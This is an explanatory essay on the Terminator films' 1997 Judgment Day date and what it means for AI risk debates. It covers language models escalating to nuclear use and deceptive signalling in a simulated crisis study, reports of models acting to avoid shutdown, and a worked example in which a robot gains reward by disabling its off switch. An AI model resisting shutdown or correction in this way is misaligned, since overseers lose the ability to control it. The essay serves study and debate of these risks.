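# Skynet's "Judgment Day" of August 29, 1997: the date in the Terminator films and its use in debates about AI

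## The date in the films: August 29, 1997 and its revisions

August 29, 1997 is the date of a fictional nuclear war in James Cameron's film *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). In the story, the United States puts a computer system named Skynet in charge of its strategic weapons. Skynet becomes self-aware, and when its operators try to switch it off, it starts a war that kills three billion people. The survivors call the war Judgment Day. The date gives the film's heroes a deadline, and nobody has defended it as a forecast. Later films and series moved it several times, but people who argue about artificial intelligence still mention the 1997 date, often as a joke.

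### The first film

Cameron directed the first film, *The Terminator* (1984), and wrote it with its producer, Gale Anne Hurd. In 2029, a human resistance under John Connor is beating Skynet's machines. As a last resort, Skynet sends a Terminator, a killing machine with living tissue over a metal skeleton, back to Los Angeles in 1984 to murder Connor's mother, Sarah, before she can have him. The resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her.

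Almost everything the audience learns about the war comes from Reese, who is vague about it. He says it will happen "a few years from now" and that defense computers, "trusted to run it all", got smart and "decided our fate in a microsecond". He gives no year, which is understandable because he grew up in the ruins afterwards and most records from before the war are gone. He also doesn't mention the attempt to switch Skynet off or the strike on Russia, which people now remember as central to Skynet but which come from the sequel.

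*For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), an Associated Press article about a real AI hacking incident, recounts the legend that the film began with a fever dream during a bout of food poisoning. The early written version also suggests that Cameron did not start from an idea about computers. *Terminator* (Cameron, 1982), a prose outline for the screenplay, opens in "The Present" with a naked man appearing in a Los Angeles schoolyard. Its first pages describe a pursuit in which he takes clothes, a car and guns, then works through the Sarah Connors in the telephone directory.

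The nuclear war in the first film's backstory drew on the Cold War. Cyberdyne Systems, a fictional company, builds Skynet for the American commands that ran the bombers, the missiles and the early warning network. Filmgoers already knew the fear that such a system might take the decision to launch away from people. In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war. Cameron changed the premise by having Reese say that Skynet saw all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side".

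### August 1997, step by step

The sequel takes place in 1995. John Connor is ten and lives with foster parents, and Sarah is in a psychiatric hospital because she violently tried to stop a war nobody else believes in. Skynet has sent a second assassin, the shape-shifting T-1000, to kill the boy. The adult John has sent back a captured and reprogrammed Terminator to guard him.

Cameron and his co-writer, William Wisher, put the date in the first minutes of *Terminator 2*. "Three billion human lives ended on August 29th, 1997," Sarah says in her opening narration, as transcribed by the fan site Movie Mistakes. For viewers in July 1991, that date was six years away. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the film, which describes the holocaust as "due to arrive in August 1997", the nearness of nuclear disaster hangs over what is otherwise an action thriller.

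The full chronology comes later, when Sarah questions the Terminator about how Skynet came to exist. It begins with Miles Dyson, director of special projects at Cyberdyne, who is a few months from finishing a revolutionary microprocessor. He has been working backwards from a damaged chip and an arm, which Cyberdyne salvaged from the Terminator that Sarah destroyed in 1984. Filmsite quotes him explaining that the chip "didn't work, but it gave us ideas". Skynet therefore exists because of a machine that it sent into the past, a loop that the later films return to.

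Within three years Cyberdyne becomes the largest supplier of military computer systems. The Air Force fits its stealth bombers with Cyberdyne computers and flies them without crews, and their operational record is perfect. Congress then passes the Skynet Funding Bill. The Terminator lists these events without linking them, but their order suggests that Congress funded Skynet because giving computers control of the bombers had worked.

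Two dates in August follow, and they are easy to run together. On August 4, 1997, Skynet goes online and "human decisions are removed from strategic defense". Nothing goes wrong that day. Skynet begins to learn "at a geometric rate", meaning that its knowledge or ability multiplies by some constant factor in each period of time; the dialogue does not specify the factor or what exactly is growing. Twenty-five days later, at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on Friday, August 29, it becomes self-aware. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2017), published on the twentieth anniversary, keeps the two apart correctly: activation on the 4th, independent thought on the 29th. (In Los Angeles, where most of the film takes place, the clocks would still have shown 11:14 p.m. on the 28th.)

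The war follows from the operators' reaction. "In a panic, they try to pull the plug," the Terminator says, and Sarah adds that Skynet fights back. The dialogue leaves fairly open whether Skynet acts from malice or self-preservation. It fires American missiles at targets in Russia, and John asks, "Aren't they our friends now?" The Terminator replies that Skynet knows the Russian counterattack "will eliminate its enemies over here". A poster on the Russian forum Linux.org.ru copied out the exchange in *Пересматривая классику* ("Rewatching the Classics").

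That exchange updated a Cold War plot. When the film opened on July 3, 1991, relations between Washington and Moscow had improved, and the Soviet Union would dissolve in less than six months. Cameron and Wisher no longer needed two hostile governments, only two arsenals, one under Skynet's control and the other still ready for retaliation.

The timeline in the films doesn't quite fit a war in 1997. Loepelmann (2002) points out in *The Terminator FAQ* that the script of *Terminator 2* gives John's birthday as February 28, 1985 and his age as ten, which puts most of the action in the summer of 1995. The Terminator's "three years" from then would be 1998, a year too late for the war, though he may be rounding. Loepelmann traces the problem to the first film, where a policeman tells Reese that the day is Thursday, May 12. The film is set in 1984, when May 12 fell on a Saturday. It fell on a Thursday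 in 1983, when Cameron was writing the screenplay. If the first story had happened in 1983, John would have turned ten in 1994, and "three years" later would be 1997.

### The ending in which nothing happens

At the end of the film, Sarah, John, the Terminator and a repentant Dyson destroy Dyson's work. Dyson dies in the raid on Cyberdyne. The others drop the old chip and arm into a vat of molten steel, and the Terminator then has Sarah lower it into the vat too, so that no other engineer can learn from its own chip.

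Cameron then filmed a scene showing that Judgment Day did not happen. An elderly Sarah sits by a playground in Washington, with futuristic buildings behind the Capitol, and talks into a small recorder. "August 29th, 1997 came and went," she says. "Nothing much happened. Michael Jackson turned forty." She recalls that people went to work, complained and watched television, and that she wanted to run through the street telling everyone that each day from then on was a gift. "Instead, I got drunk," she says. John, now a senator, pushes his daughter on a swing, and Sarah remarks that he fights his war with common sense and hope.

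Loepelmann transcribed the scene, and the version on IMDb, the film database, matches his except for small differences, such as "the way" where Sarah plainly says "the war". The joke about Michael Jackson is wrong by a year. August 29 was the singer's birthday, but he was born in 1958 and turned thirty-nine in 1997. Sarah also places the war that never happened "thirty years ago", which would set the scene in 2027, while other descriptions set it in 2029, the year the Terminators come from.

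Cameron dropped the scene before release. In interviews that Loepelmann quotes, he recalled that the finished film felt "a little too...'sweet'" with this ending, and that a screening seemed to confirm his doubts. He also had a thematic reason. If people can change the future, he reasoned, they have to keep fighting over it, and no single act wins the fight for good, so "why tie it up with a bow?" He replaced the scene with a shot of a dark road and a few lines from Sarah about the "unknown future", which she faces for the first time with hope.

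The change affected the plot as well as the mood. With the playground scene, the film shows that the date passes and the war never comes. The released version ends in 1995, two years before the date, when Sarah has reason to hope but can't be sure. Home viewers later got the playground ending, first as a supplement and then as part of an extended version hidden on a DVD that the distributor Artisan released on August 29, 2000. One way to unlock that version was to enter 82997 on the remote control.

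### The later dates

Cameron meant the second film to be the last. By the time other filmmakers continued the story, August 29, 1997 had passed in the real world without a war, so they had to move Judgment Day to a later date if they wanted it to threaten the present. When a later story changes facts established in an earlier one, the change is called a retcon, short for "retroactive continuity".

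| Title | Date of Judgment Day | Distance from release | What starts the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | August 29, 1997 | 6 years ahead | Skynet, a defense computer that grows out of Cyberdyne's chip |
| *Terminator 3* (2003) | July 2004 | 1 year ahead | Skynet as software spread across the internet |
| *The Sarah Connor Chronicles* (2008–2009) | April 21, 2011 | 3 years ahead | Skynet, with possible roots in a chess program |
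| *Terminator Genisys* (2015) | October 2017 | 2 years ahead | Skynet as a consumer operating system |
| *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) | None given | – | Legion, a separate AI for cyberwarfare |
| *Terminator Zero* (2024) | August 29, 1997 | 27 years behind | Skynet again |

In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines*, the 1997 date passes without incident, and Sarah later dies of leukemia. John, now a drifter in his twenties, believes they won, but a new Terminator tells him, "You only postponed it." A military software unit under a lieutenant general, Robert Brewster, has obtained Cyberdyne's patents and built its own Skynet. A computer virus, which is actually Skynet, is spreading through civilian and military networks, and Brewster's staff give Skynet free rein to remove it. Accounts usually date the war that follows to July 2004 but differ on the day.

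John and Brewster's daughter Kate fight their way to a base in the Sierra Nevada to destroy Skynet's central core, but this version of Skynet has no core and runs on thousands of ordinary computers. The base turns out to be a shelter, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Terminator 3* entry describes as built to withstand the coming holocaust, and the two stay there during the nuclear attack. *Terminator Salvation* (2009) is set among the survivors in 2018 and gives no new date for Judgment Day.

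The television series *The Sarah Connor Chronicles* ignores the third film and moves the start of the war to April 21, 2011. Andrew Goode, a former Cyberdyne intern, has privately continued Dyson's work and built a chess computer that he calls the Turk. After his death it passes to a technology company whose chief executive is secretly a Terminator. The writers also moved the events of the second film from 1995 to 1997, as the fan-run Terminator Wiki notes, citing dialogue in two episodes. One of those episodes dates Sarah's escape from the hospital to June 8, less than twelve weeks before the original Judgment Day. The Fox network cancelled the series in 2009.

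*Terminator Genisys* gives the most literal reason for a delay, one that depends on the loop around Dyson's chip. In the original timeline, Judgment Day took place on August 29, 1997, as in the second film. Further time travel then changes Sarah's childhood so that she is raised by a Terminator. When the assassin of 1984 arrives, her guardian destroys it and leaves no wreckage for Cyberdyne to copy. By the Terminator Wiki's account, Skynet therefore comes online twenty years late, in October 2017. It takes the form of Genisys, an operating system meant to link all of a person's devices and the armed forces. Unlike the operators of 1997, the public eagerly awaits the launch. Sarah and Reese stop Skynet before it can begin the war.

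*Terminator: Dark Fate*, which Cameron co-produced, ignores the events of every film after the second. August 29, 1997 passes, and Skynet never exists, but a Terminator it had already sent back kills John in 1998. Decades later, a soldier who has never heard of Skynet arrives from a different future to protect a young Mexican woman, Dani Ramos, from the machines of Legion, an AI built for cyberwarfare. No one in the film says what day Legion turns on its makers.

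The animated series *Terminator Zero*, which Netflix released on August 29, 2024, returns to the original date. It is set in Tokyo in the days around August 29, 1997, when Skynet attacks. A scientist, Malcolm Lee, has built a rival AI named Kokoro, hoping it can counter Skynet, and a Terminator from 2022 comes to kill him. The series can restore the old date because a traveler to the past starts a new timeline without changing the earlier one, so the attack still happens in this timeline even though Sarah prevented it in another.

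### From preventing the war to delaying it

The revised dates are part of a larger change in what the heroes can hope to do. Reese tells Sarah that "the future is not set", and Cameron considered early on letting her act on it. Loepelmann describes a scene Cameron cut from the first film, in which Sarah begs Reese to help her attack Cyberdyne and prevent the war, but he refuses. Seven years later, Cameron built the second half of the sequel around the same idea.

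In the second film, prevention makes sense because Skynet has a single origin. One engineer in one laboratory is copying one broken chip, so eliminating all three should prevent the war. In the third film, the patents outlive the laboratory, another group of engineers takes over, and the finished program has no central computer to destroy. In *Dark Fate*, the plan to stop Skynet succeeds completely, but someone else builds a different AI, Legion. By then the premise had changed from a particular computer turning on humanity on a particular date to the broader claim that some military AI will eventually do so, which can't be refuted by a date passing without a war.

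In *Terminator vs. Terminator*, an essay written in 1991, Paul Brians, a scholar of nuclear war in fiction, called the story "a survivalist fantasy arguing that nuclear war is inevitable", in which the only hope lies in learning to fight well afterwards (Brians, 1995). This reading is hard to reconcile with the second film, in which Sarah stockpiles weapons for years but then tries to prevent the war. It closely fits the third, in which the Terminator knows that John cannot stop the war and its real mission is to get him and Kate into the shelter alive.

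The simplest explanation for the shift is commercial. A sequel needs a threat, and Skynet would no longer have been one if Sarah had prevented the war for good. The filmmakers kept the new dates close for the same reason. From 2003 to 2015, every new Judgment Day fell within three years of the release that introduced it, whereas the original date had been six years away. The new dates have also passed.

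## The prediction compared with what has happened

August 29, 1997 is a predicted date only within the story. The Terminator comes from a future in which the war took place, so it knows the date. It tells Sarah and John what will happen if they do nothing, and they act to stop it. The prediction is that Skynet will attack on that day if nobody stops Dyson, so the heroes can prevent the war without proving the Terminator wrong.

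The conditions that lead to Judgment Day in the film were never met in the real world. There was no Cyberdyne and no Skynet Funding Bill. Cameron never offered the date as a forecast, and people, including the film's fans, expected an uneventful Friday. It makes more sense to check which parts of the scenario exist now than to judge the date as a prediction.

### AI in the year of Judgment Day

In May 1997, three months before the date in the films, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in New York. Deep Blue was the most famous AI system in the world, and it could only play chess. It searched roughly 200 million positions a second on custom chips and scored them with rules that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. It did not learn during the match, so when the engineers wanted it to play differently, they changed the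 program between games.

One technical detail in the film still matches current AI. The Terminator describes its processor as a neural net, a program that learns from examples through many simple connected units. In 1997 banks used neural networks to read the handwritten amounts on checks, and today's language models are far larger neural networks.

### Uncrewed bombers and the decision to launch

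In the film, stealth bombers fly perfectly without crews before Skynet is given control of nuclear weapons. The real stealth bomber of 1997, the B-2, had a crew of two and still does. Its successor, the B-21, first flew in 2023 with people aboard, although the Air Force wanted a design that could later fly without them. Some smaller military aircraft already fly without crews aboard. American operators first fired missiles from a Predator drone in combat in 2001, but they flew it from the ground rather than handing control to a computer.

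In the films' story, the decisive step comes on August 4, when the government takes people out of strategic defense. Official American policy is the opposite. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The Biden administration made a similar promise in its Nuclear Posture Review that October and repeated it alongside a memorandum on AI two years later, as Liang (2024) reports in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. Congress added a statement of policy to the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. It says, in effect, that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders, but it bans no particular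 system.

(The nearest real counterpart to Skynet was Soviet. A system called Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985, could send launch orders to the missile force if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to approve.)

On November 16, 2024, China joined in when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The statement was a sentence in a meeting summary, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that it was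 not a formal agreement.

Neither the US nor China appears to have withdrawn the commitment, but the evidence that Donald Trump has adopted it is indirect. In May 2026, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, and Chatham House, in *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), were still suggesting that Trump reaffirm it. That September, he and Xi agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

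Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 sentence and would presumably cover a nuclear strike, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A separate declaration with Russia promised talks on nuclear risks but set no timetable for them and contained no new arms-control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026).

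The film's August 4 has not happened, and the governments concerned say they don't want it to. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), they have found it relatively easy to disavow an AI that launches nuclear weapons on its own, yet they have made no formal commitment to renounce one. The harder problem is AI's role in "informing" the decision, because a president could keep sole authority to launch and still depend on software for the warning, the analysis and the list of options.

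### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examines how current language models behave when they make these decisions in a simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

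On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but no numbers showing which were more extreme. Both sides moved at the same time. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side that had the accident.

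| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are smaller ones meant for military targets in the disputed area. The last column is based on very few games. The percentages fit 14 games per model, if a model's match against itself counts twice, so Gemini's 7 percent is one game, in which it deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2's 14 percent is two games, and in both the accident rule moved a lesser choice to the top of the ladder.

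GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, when running out of time could mean final defeat. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so Payne is right to call the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. History is a harsh standard for a game, though, because human players also know that nobody will die and may use the weapons more freely than real leaders have. An earlier experiment that Payne describes offers a better comparison. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a US-China crisis to language models and to national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

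These results are a good reason to keep language models away from launch decisions, and perhaps from advising on them. They are weaker evidence that an AI would act like Skynet, which has real missiles and attacks on its own initiative. The models had no weapons and were playing national leaders at a researcher's request, in crises he had designed to be severe.

### Self-awareness

Skynet's becoming self-aware at 2:14 a.m. has the most precise time in the scenario and is the hardest part to check. No existing instrument could have recorded it, and researchers have no agreed test for self-awareness in a machine, partly because they don't agree on what the word should mean.

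Payne reports "metacognitive self-awareness" in all three models, meaning that they assessed their own abilities, such as how well they forecast an opponent's moves, and that he could compare those assessments with their results. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. Such self-assessment is a kind of self-knowledge and is useful to measure. Whether the model has conscious experience is a separate question. Asking the model doesn't settle it, because a system trained on human writing can produce fluent sentences about its inner life whether or not it has one.

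The film doesn't distinguish between these meanings. Skynet seems to acquire a mind, an understanding of its situation and a will to survive in the same minute on August 29. A real system might have one without the others.

### Twenty-five days at "a geometric rate"

Skynet has 25 days to learn before it becomes self-aware. The film gives no rate, so how far it gets depends on the rate one assumes. If Skynet's ability doubled every day, it would end up about 33.6 million (2^25) times as able as it began. If its ability doubled every week, the factor would be about 12.

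The best-known real figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 110 days. At that pace, that length would grow by about 17 percent in 25 days (2^(25/110) ≈ 1.17), and 25 doublings would take about seven and a half years.

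The doubling time seems fairly reliable. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. With an error of that size, growth over 25 days would be between 15 and 19 percent.

Comparing 17 percent with 33 million does not show that the film was wrong by an enormous factor, because doubling a model's "time horizon" does not double its ability. The time horizon, which METR measures, is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*). In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute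 tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, raises the more basic objection that AI capability has no scale like temperature's, on which each degree is the same increase. A test can show that one model is better than another without showing how many times better. If that is right, "33 million times as able" has no clear meaning, even for Skynet. Time horizons at least have a unit, but they are also hard to interpret at that size. Doubling a one-hour horizon 25 times gives a task that would take one person about 3,800 years, working without sleep.

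Skynet is also a single machine that improves itself while it is running, whereas METR's trend covers a series of models, each of which a company trained, released and eventually replaced. The closest thing to Skynet's self-improvement in 2026 is AI that helps to build its successors, and the evidence on how much it helps is mixed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a job that takes judgment, its staff found none of the designs useful.

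### Do missed doomsday dates discredit later warnings?

People who joke about August 29, 1997 are often making a serious argument that current warnings about AI deserve little attention because the many earlier predictions of the end of the world have all failed. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, made a version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Scientific American, 2017). He cited "the zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions" and the gradual development of AI, and concluded that there was plenty of time to build in safeguards.

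Shermer also borrowed a point from the engineer Alan Winfield, who listed five things that must all happen before AI becomes a catastrophe, from building a human-level system to failing to pull the plug. All five together can be improbable even if no single step is. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. But if each has a 90 percent chance, it is 59 percent, so we can't infer much about the risk from the number of steps without good reasons for the probability assigned to each one.

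The premise that progress would be gradual has held up poorly since 2017. A doubling every 3.6 months is hard to call slow, and it leaves less time for the safeguards Shermer had in mind.

The track record is a better argument, but a missed date refutes only a claim about timing. Someone who wrongly predicted a catastrophe by 1997 may still be right that one will happen. The miss should lower their confidence somewhat, and how much depends on what they expected. Suppose that in 1997 someone gave an AI catastrophe a 50 percent chance of ever happening and thought that, if it came, it was equally likely in any of the next hundred years. After 29 years without one, their estimate should be about 42 percent. If they had spread the same 50 percent evenly over thirty years, it should be about 3 percent. Forecasters who keep announcing that the end is close deservedly lose credibility.

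The failure of an old prediction counts more against a new one if both were made in similar ways. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844, a date they had worked out from the Book of Daniel. The failure of that prediction is strong evidence against their method, but it has little bearing on a warning based on software tests. The 1997 date is even weaker evidence against such a warning, because Cameron needed a deadline for a plot and wasn't using a forecasting method.

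If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Anyone alive to count will find that zero percent of such predictions have come true, whether the danger was negligible or the species was lucky, so the count can't be used to tell which. This removes one reason for confidence but doesn't make extinction any more likely, and people who fear extinction still have to justify that fear on other grounds.

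The reply that nobody would be alive to see a doomsday prediction come true works only for predictions that leave no survivors. In the films, Skynet kills three billion of the world's nearly six billion people, and the survivors name the war and remember the date.

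## Is Skynet a fair picture of the danger from AI?

Many people who work on AI dislike it when others liken the danger from real AI to Skynet or the killer robots in the Terminator films. Some think the comparison makes people fear an imaginary danger, while others think it makes a real one look silly. A few writers defend the comparison.

### Three views of the comparison

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, reject both the film's picture of AI and the fear of an AI takeover. They accept that machines may become very intelligent but see no reason why they would then seek power. They argue that intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't supply them. Animals try to survive because natural selection favored those that did. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped to win dominance,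 so people tend to confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. AI never went through natural selection, so it never needed a survival instinct.

Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. They infer from this that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They still expect armies to use AI, and say that superintelligent robots might even fight a third world war, but under human command.

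Kelsey Piper, a journalist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, think the danger from AI is real but the film is misleading. On a podcast in 2021, Piper said that stories in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk because people find them ridiculous. In 2018, Yudkowsky complained about journalists who illustrate every article with a Terminator, and said that nobody on his side expects computers to turn hostile for no reason. The pseudonymous writer skluug cites both remarks in a 2022 essay, but disagrees with Piper and Yudkowsky about the film.

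Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, told Danny Fortson of the London *Times* that he gives no interview until the journalist promises not to illustrate it with a Terminator. Still, a review of one of his books appeared with a Terminator robot, and Euronews titled an October 2026 article on AI catastrophe *The 'Terminator scenario'*. Russell has made frightening films himself, including the short *Slaughterbots* (2017), which shows tiny drones hunting people down. The drones are an example of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision.

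He thinks the Terminator wrongly makes consciousness the source of the danger. He says nobody knows how to build a conscious machine, and he thinks a machine could be dangerous without consciousness if its objective left out something important. For example, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible might give everyone tumors so that it could test millions of drugs at once. This AI would be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, even though it followed their instruction exactly.

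According to skluug, Skynet is frightening because people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Serious concern about AI rests on the same two claims, and the androids and time travel are irrelevant to it. The journalist Matthew Yglesias agreed in *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022), published in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He wrote that the danger lies in Skynet starting the war, which happens offscreen and has "nothing to do with Schwarzenegger".

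Yglesias also defends the politics of the third film, in which destroying one laboratory only delays Skynet. Rival armies would continue, so a country that stopped would be disarming alone. Russell describes a similar problem among companies. *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that he said in February 2026 that the heads of the main AI companies each want to "disarm" but can't do so alone because investors would fire them.

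GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"* quotes Cameron as saying there is "still a danger of a Terminator-style apocalypse" if someone combines AI with nuclear weapons, where decisions may have to be made too fast for people. That danger is narrower than the one skluug describes. A machine with no aims of its own could start a war by misreading a radar signal.

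### Would a machine resist shutdown without an instinct to survive?

Zador and LeCun's article started an argument on Facebook in October 2019. A reader copied it to the forum LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will have the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. An early commenter, Elliot Olds, gave the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market, which would resist shutdown because it can't trade while it is off.

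Russell offered a simpler case, in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that "switches off" the person. Russell set this up as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to get the most reward on average. He said the robot's best plan always includes pushing the button, however small the chance of a shutdown.

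Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a shutdown is 1 percent. If the robot leaves the person alone, it can expect 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. If it pushes the button, it gets the full 1. Pushing is therefore worth 0.01 of the reward, and since nothing else counts in the robot's objective, 0.01 is enough. With a one-in-a-million chance the gain would be a millionth, which is still more than nothing. The replies to Russell amount to changing the numbers:

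| What the robot does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Leaves the person and the switch alone | 0.99 |
| Pushes the button | 1.00 |
| Pushes it, with a 5% chance that other people then stop the robot | 0.95 |
| Pushes it, with a penalty of 10 for harming anyone | −9.00 |
| Harms nobody but locks the switch away, with the same penalty in force | 1.00 |

Zador's reply corresponds to the 5 percent chance. He argued that killing people is risky because others would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. He compared the murderous plan to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, a correct solution that hardly anyone would pick. By this arithmetic, he is right as long as fighting people is riskier than tolerating them. But the risk falls as the machine gets better at avoiding retaliation, and at half a percent, pushing the button is again the better choice for it.

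Zador added that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is also something "we are trying to avoid".

LeCun's main answer was that designers would add safeguards, such as the penalty in the table. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" A large enough penalty stops the robot from harming the person. Russell's worry is illustrated in the last row, where the designer thought of violence but forgot about locks. Each added rule closes one gap, and someone has to think of that rule before a capable machine finds the gap.

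LeCun didn't expect designers to think of everything, so he wanted a way to add rules later. He also argued that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, that any machine is vulnerable to physical attack, and that people could build a second machine just to stop the first. If the two had similar computing power, he said, the specialized second machine would win every time.

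The point about finished tasks is right for fetching coffee, but Skynet's job of defending a country never ends. Russell's arithmetic also applies to adding rules later, because a machine that scores plans by its present objective will give a lower score to plans in which it accepts a new one. Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, took Russell to be worried that the guard would have weapons and could also be misaligned.

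LeCun and Russell drew different lessons from Facebook. LeCun said that it had stopped maximizing clicks years earlier, when the side effects became clear, and he saw this as how correction normally works. Russell thought the example proved his point, since a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The correction they were both describing came after the harm, and waiting until then is tolerable only if the harm leaves someone able to correct the system.

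Russell's remedy is to keep the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose the robot calculates a 90 percent chance that the coffee is welcome, worth 1, and a 10 percent chance that it will do serious harm, worth −20. If the robot disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. If it leaves the switch to a person who knows which case is true and will stop it in the bad one, the expected value is 0.9, so the robot does better by keeping the switch working. This depends on the person judging well and the robot staying uncertain, and neither is guaranteed.

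Bengio thought the two sides might differ mainly in how much risk they would accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem and that Russell wasn't. The figure was illustrative, but a 0.1 percent chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths, so someone can be very confident in the engineers and still want more safety work.

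Alex Turner, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, complains that neither side saw that they should have been debating how likely seeking power is to be the best plan, given what we believe about the objectives an AI may have. The criticism is fair, because Russell proved a result about one objective and LeCun replied that nobody would choose it.

Experiments can also help show whether real systems behave like the coffee robot. In some recent experiments, language models have acted to avoid a shutdown. Russell takes such results as evidence that models value their own existence above human lives, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. Even if he reads too much into them, Zador and LeCun's premise that AI has no evolutionary history can't rule out self-protective behavior. Language models learn from the writing of people, who do have that history,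 and could pick up the behavior by imitation.

### LeCun and Russell since 2019

LeCun now talks more about engineering than about evolution. He expects future systems to pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails, as summarized in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. But he considers the current technology, language models, "intrinsically unsafe", according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*.

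Yann LeCun still isn't worried "at all" about human extinction, he told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents, including the July hack of the company Hugging Face, on badly designed containment and said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He meant this as reassurance, but Russell could agree with all of it, because he has been warning about machines that do exactly what someone asked.

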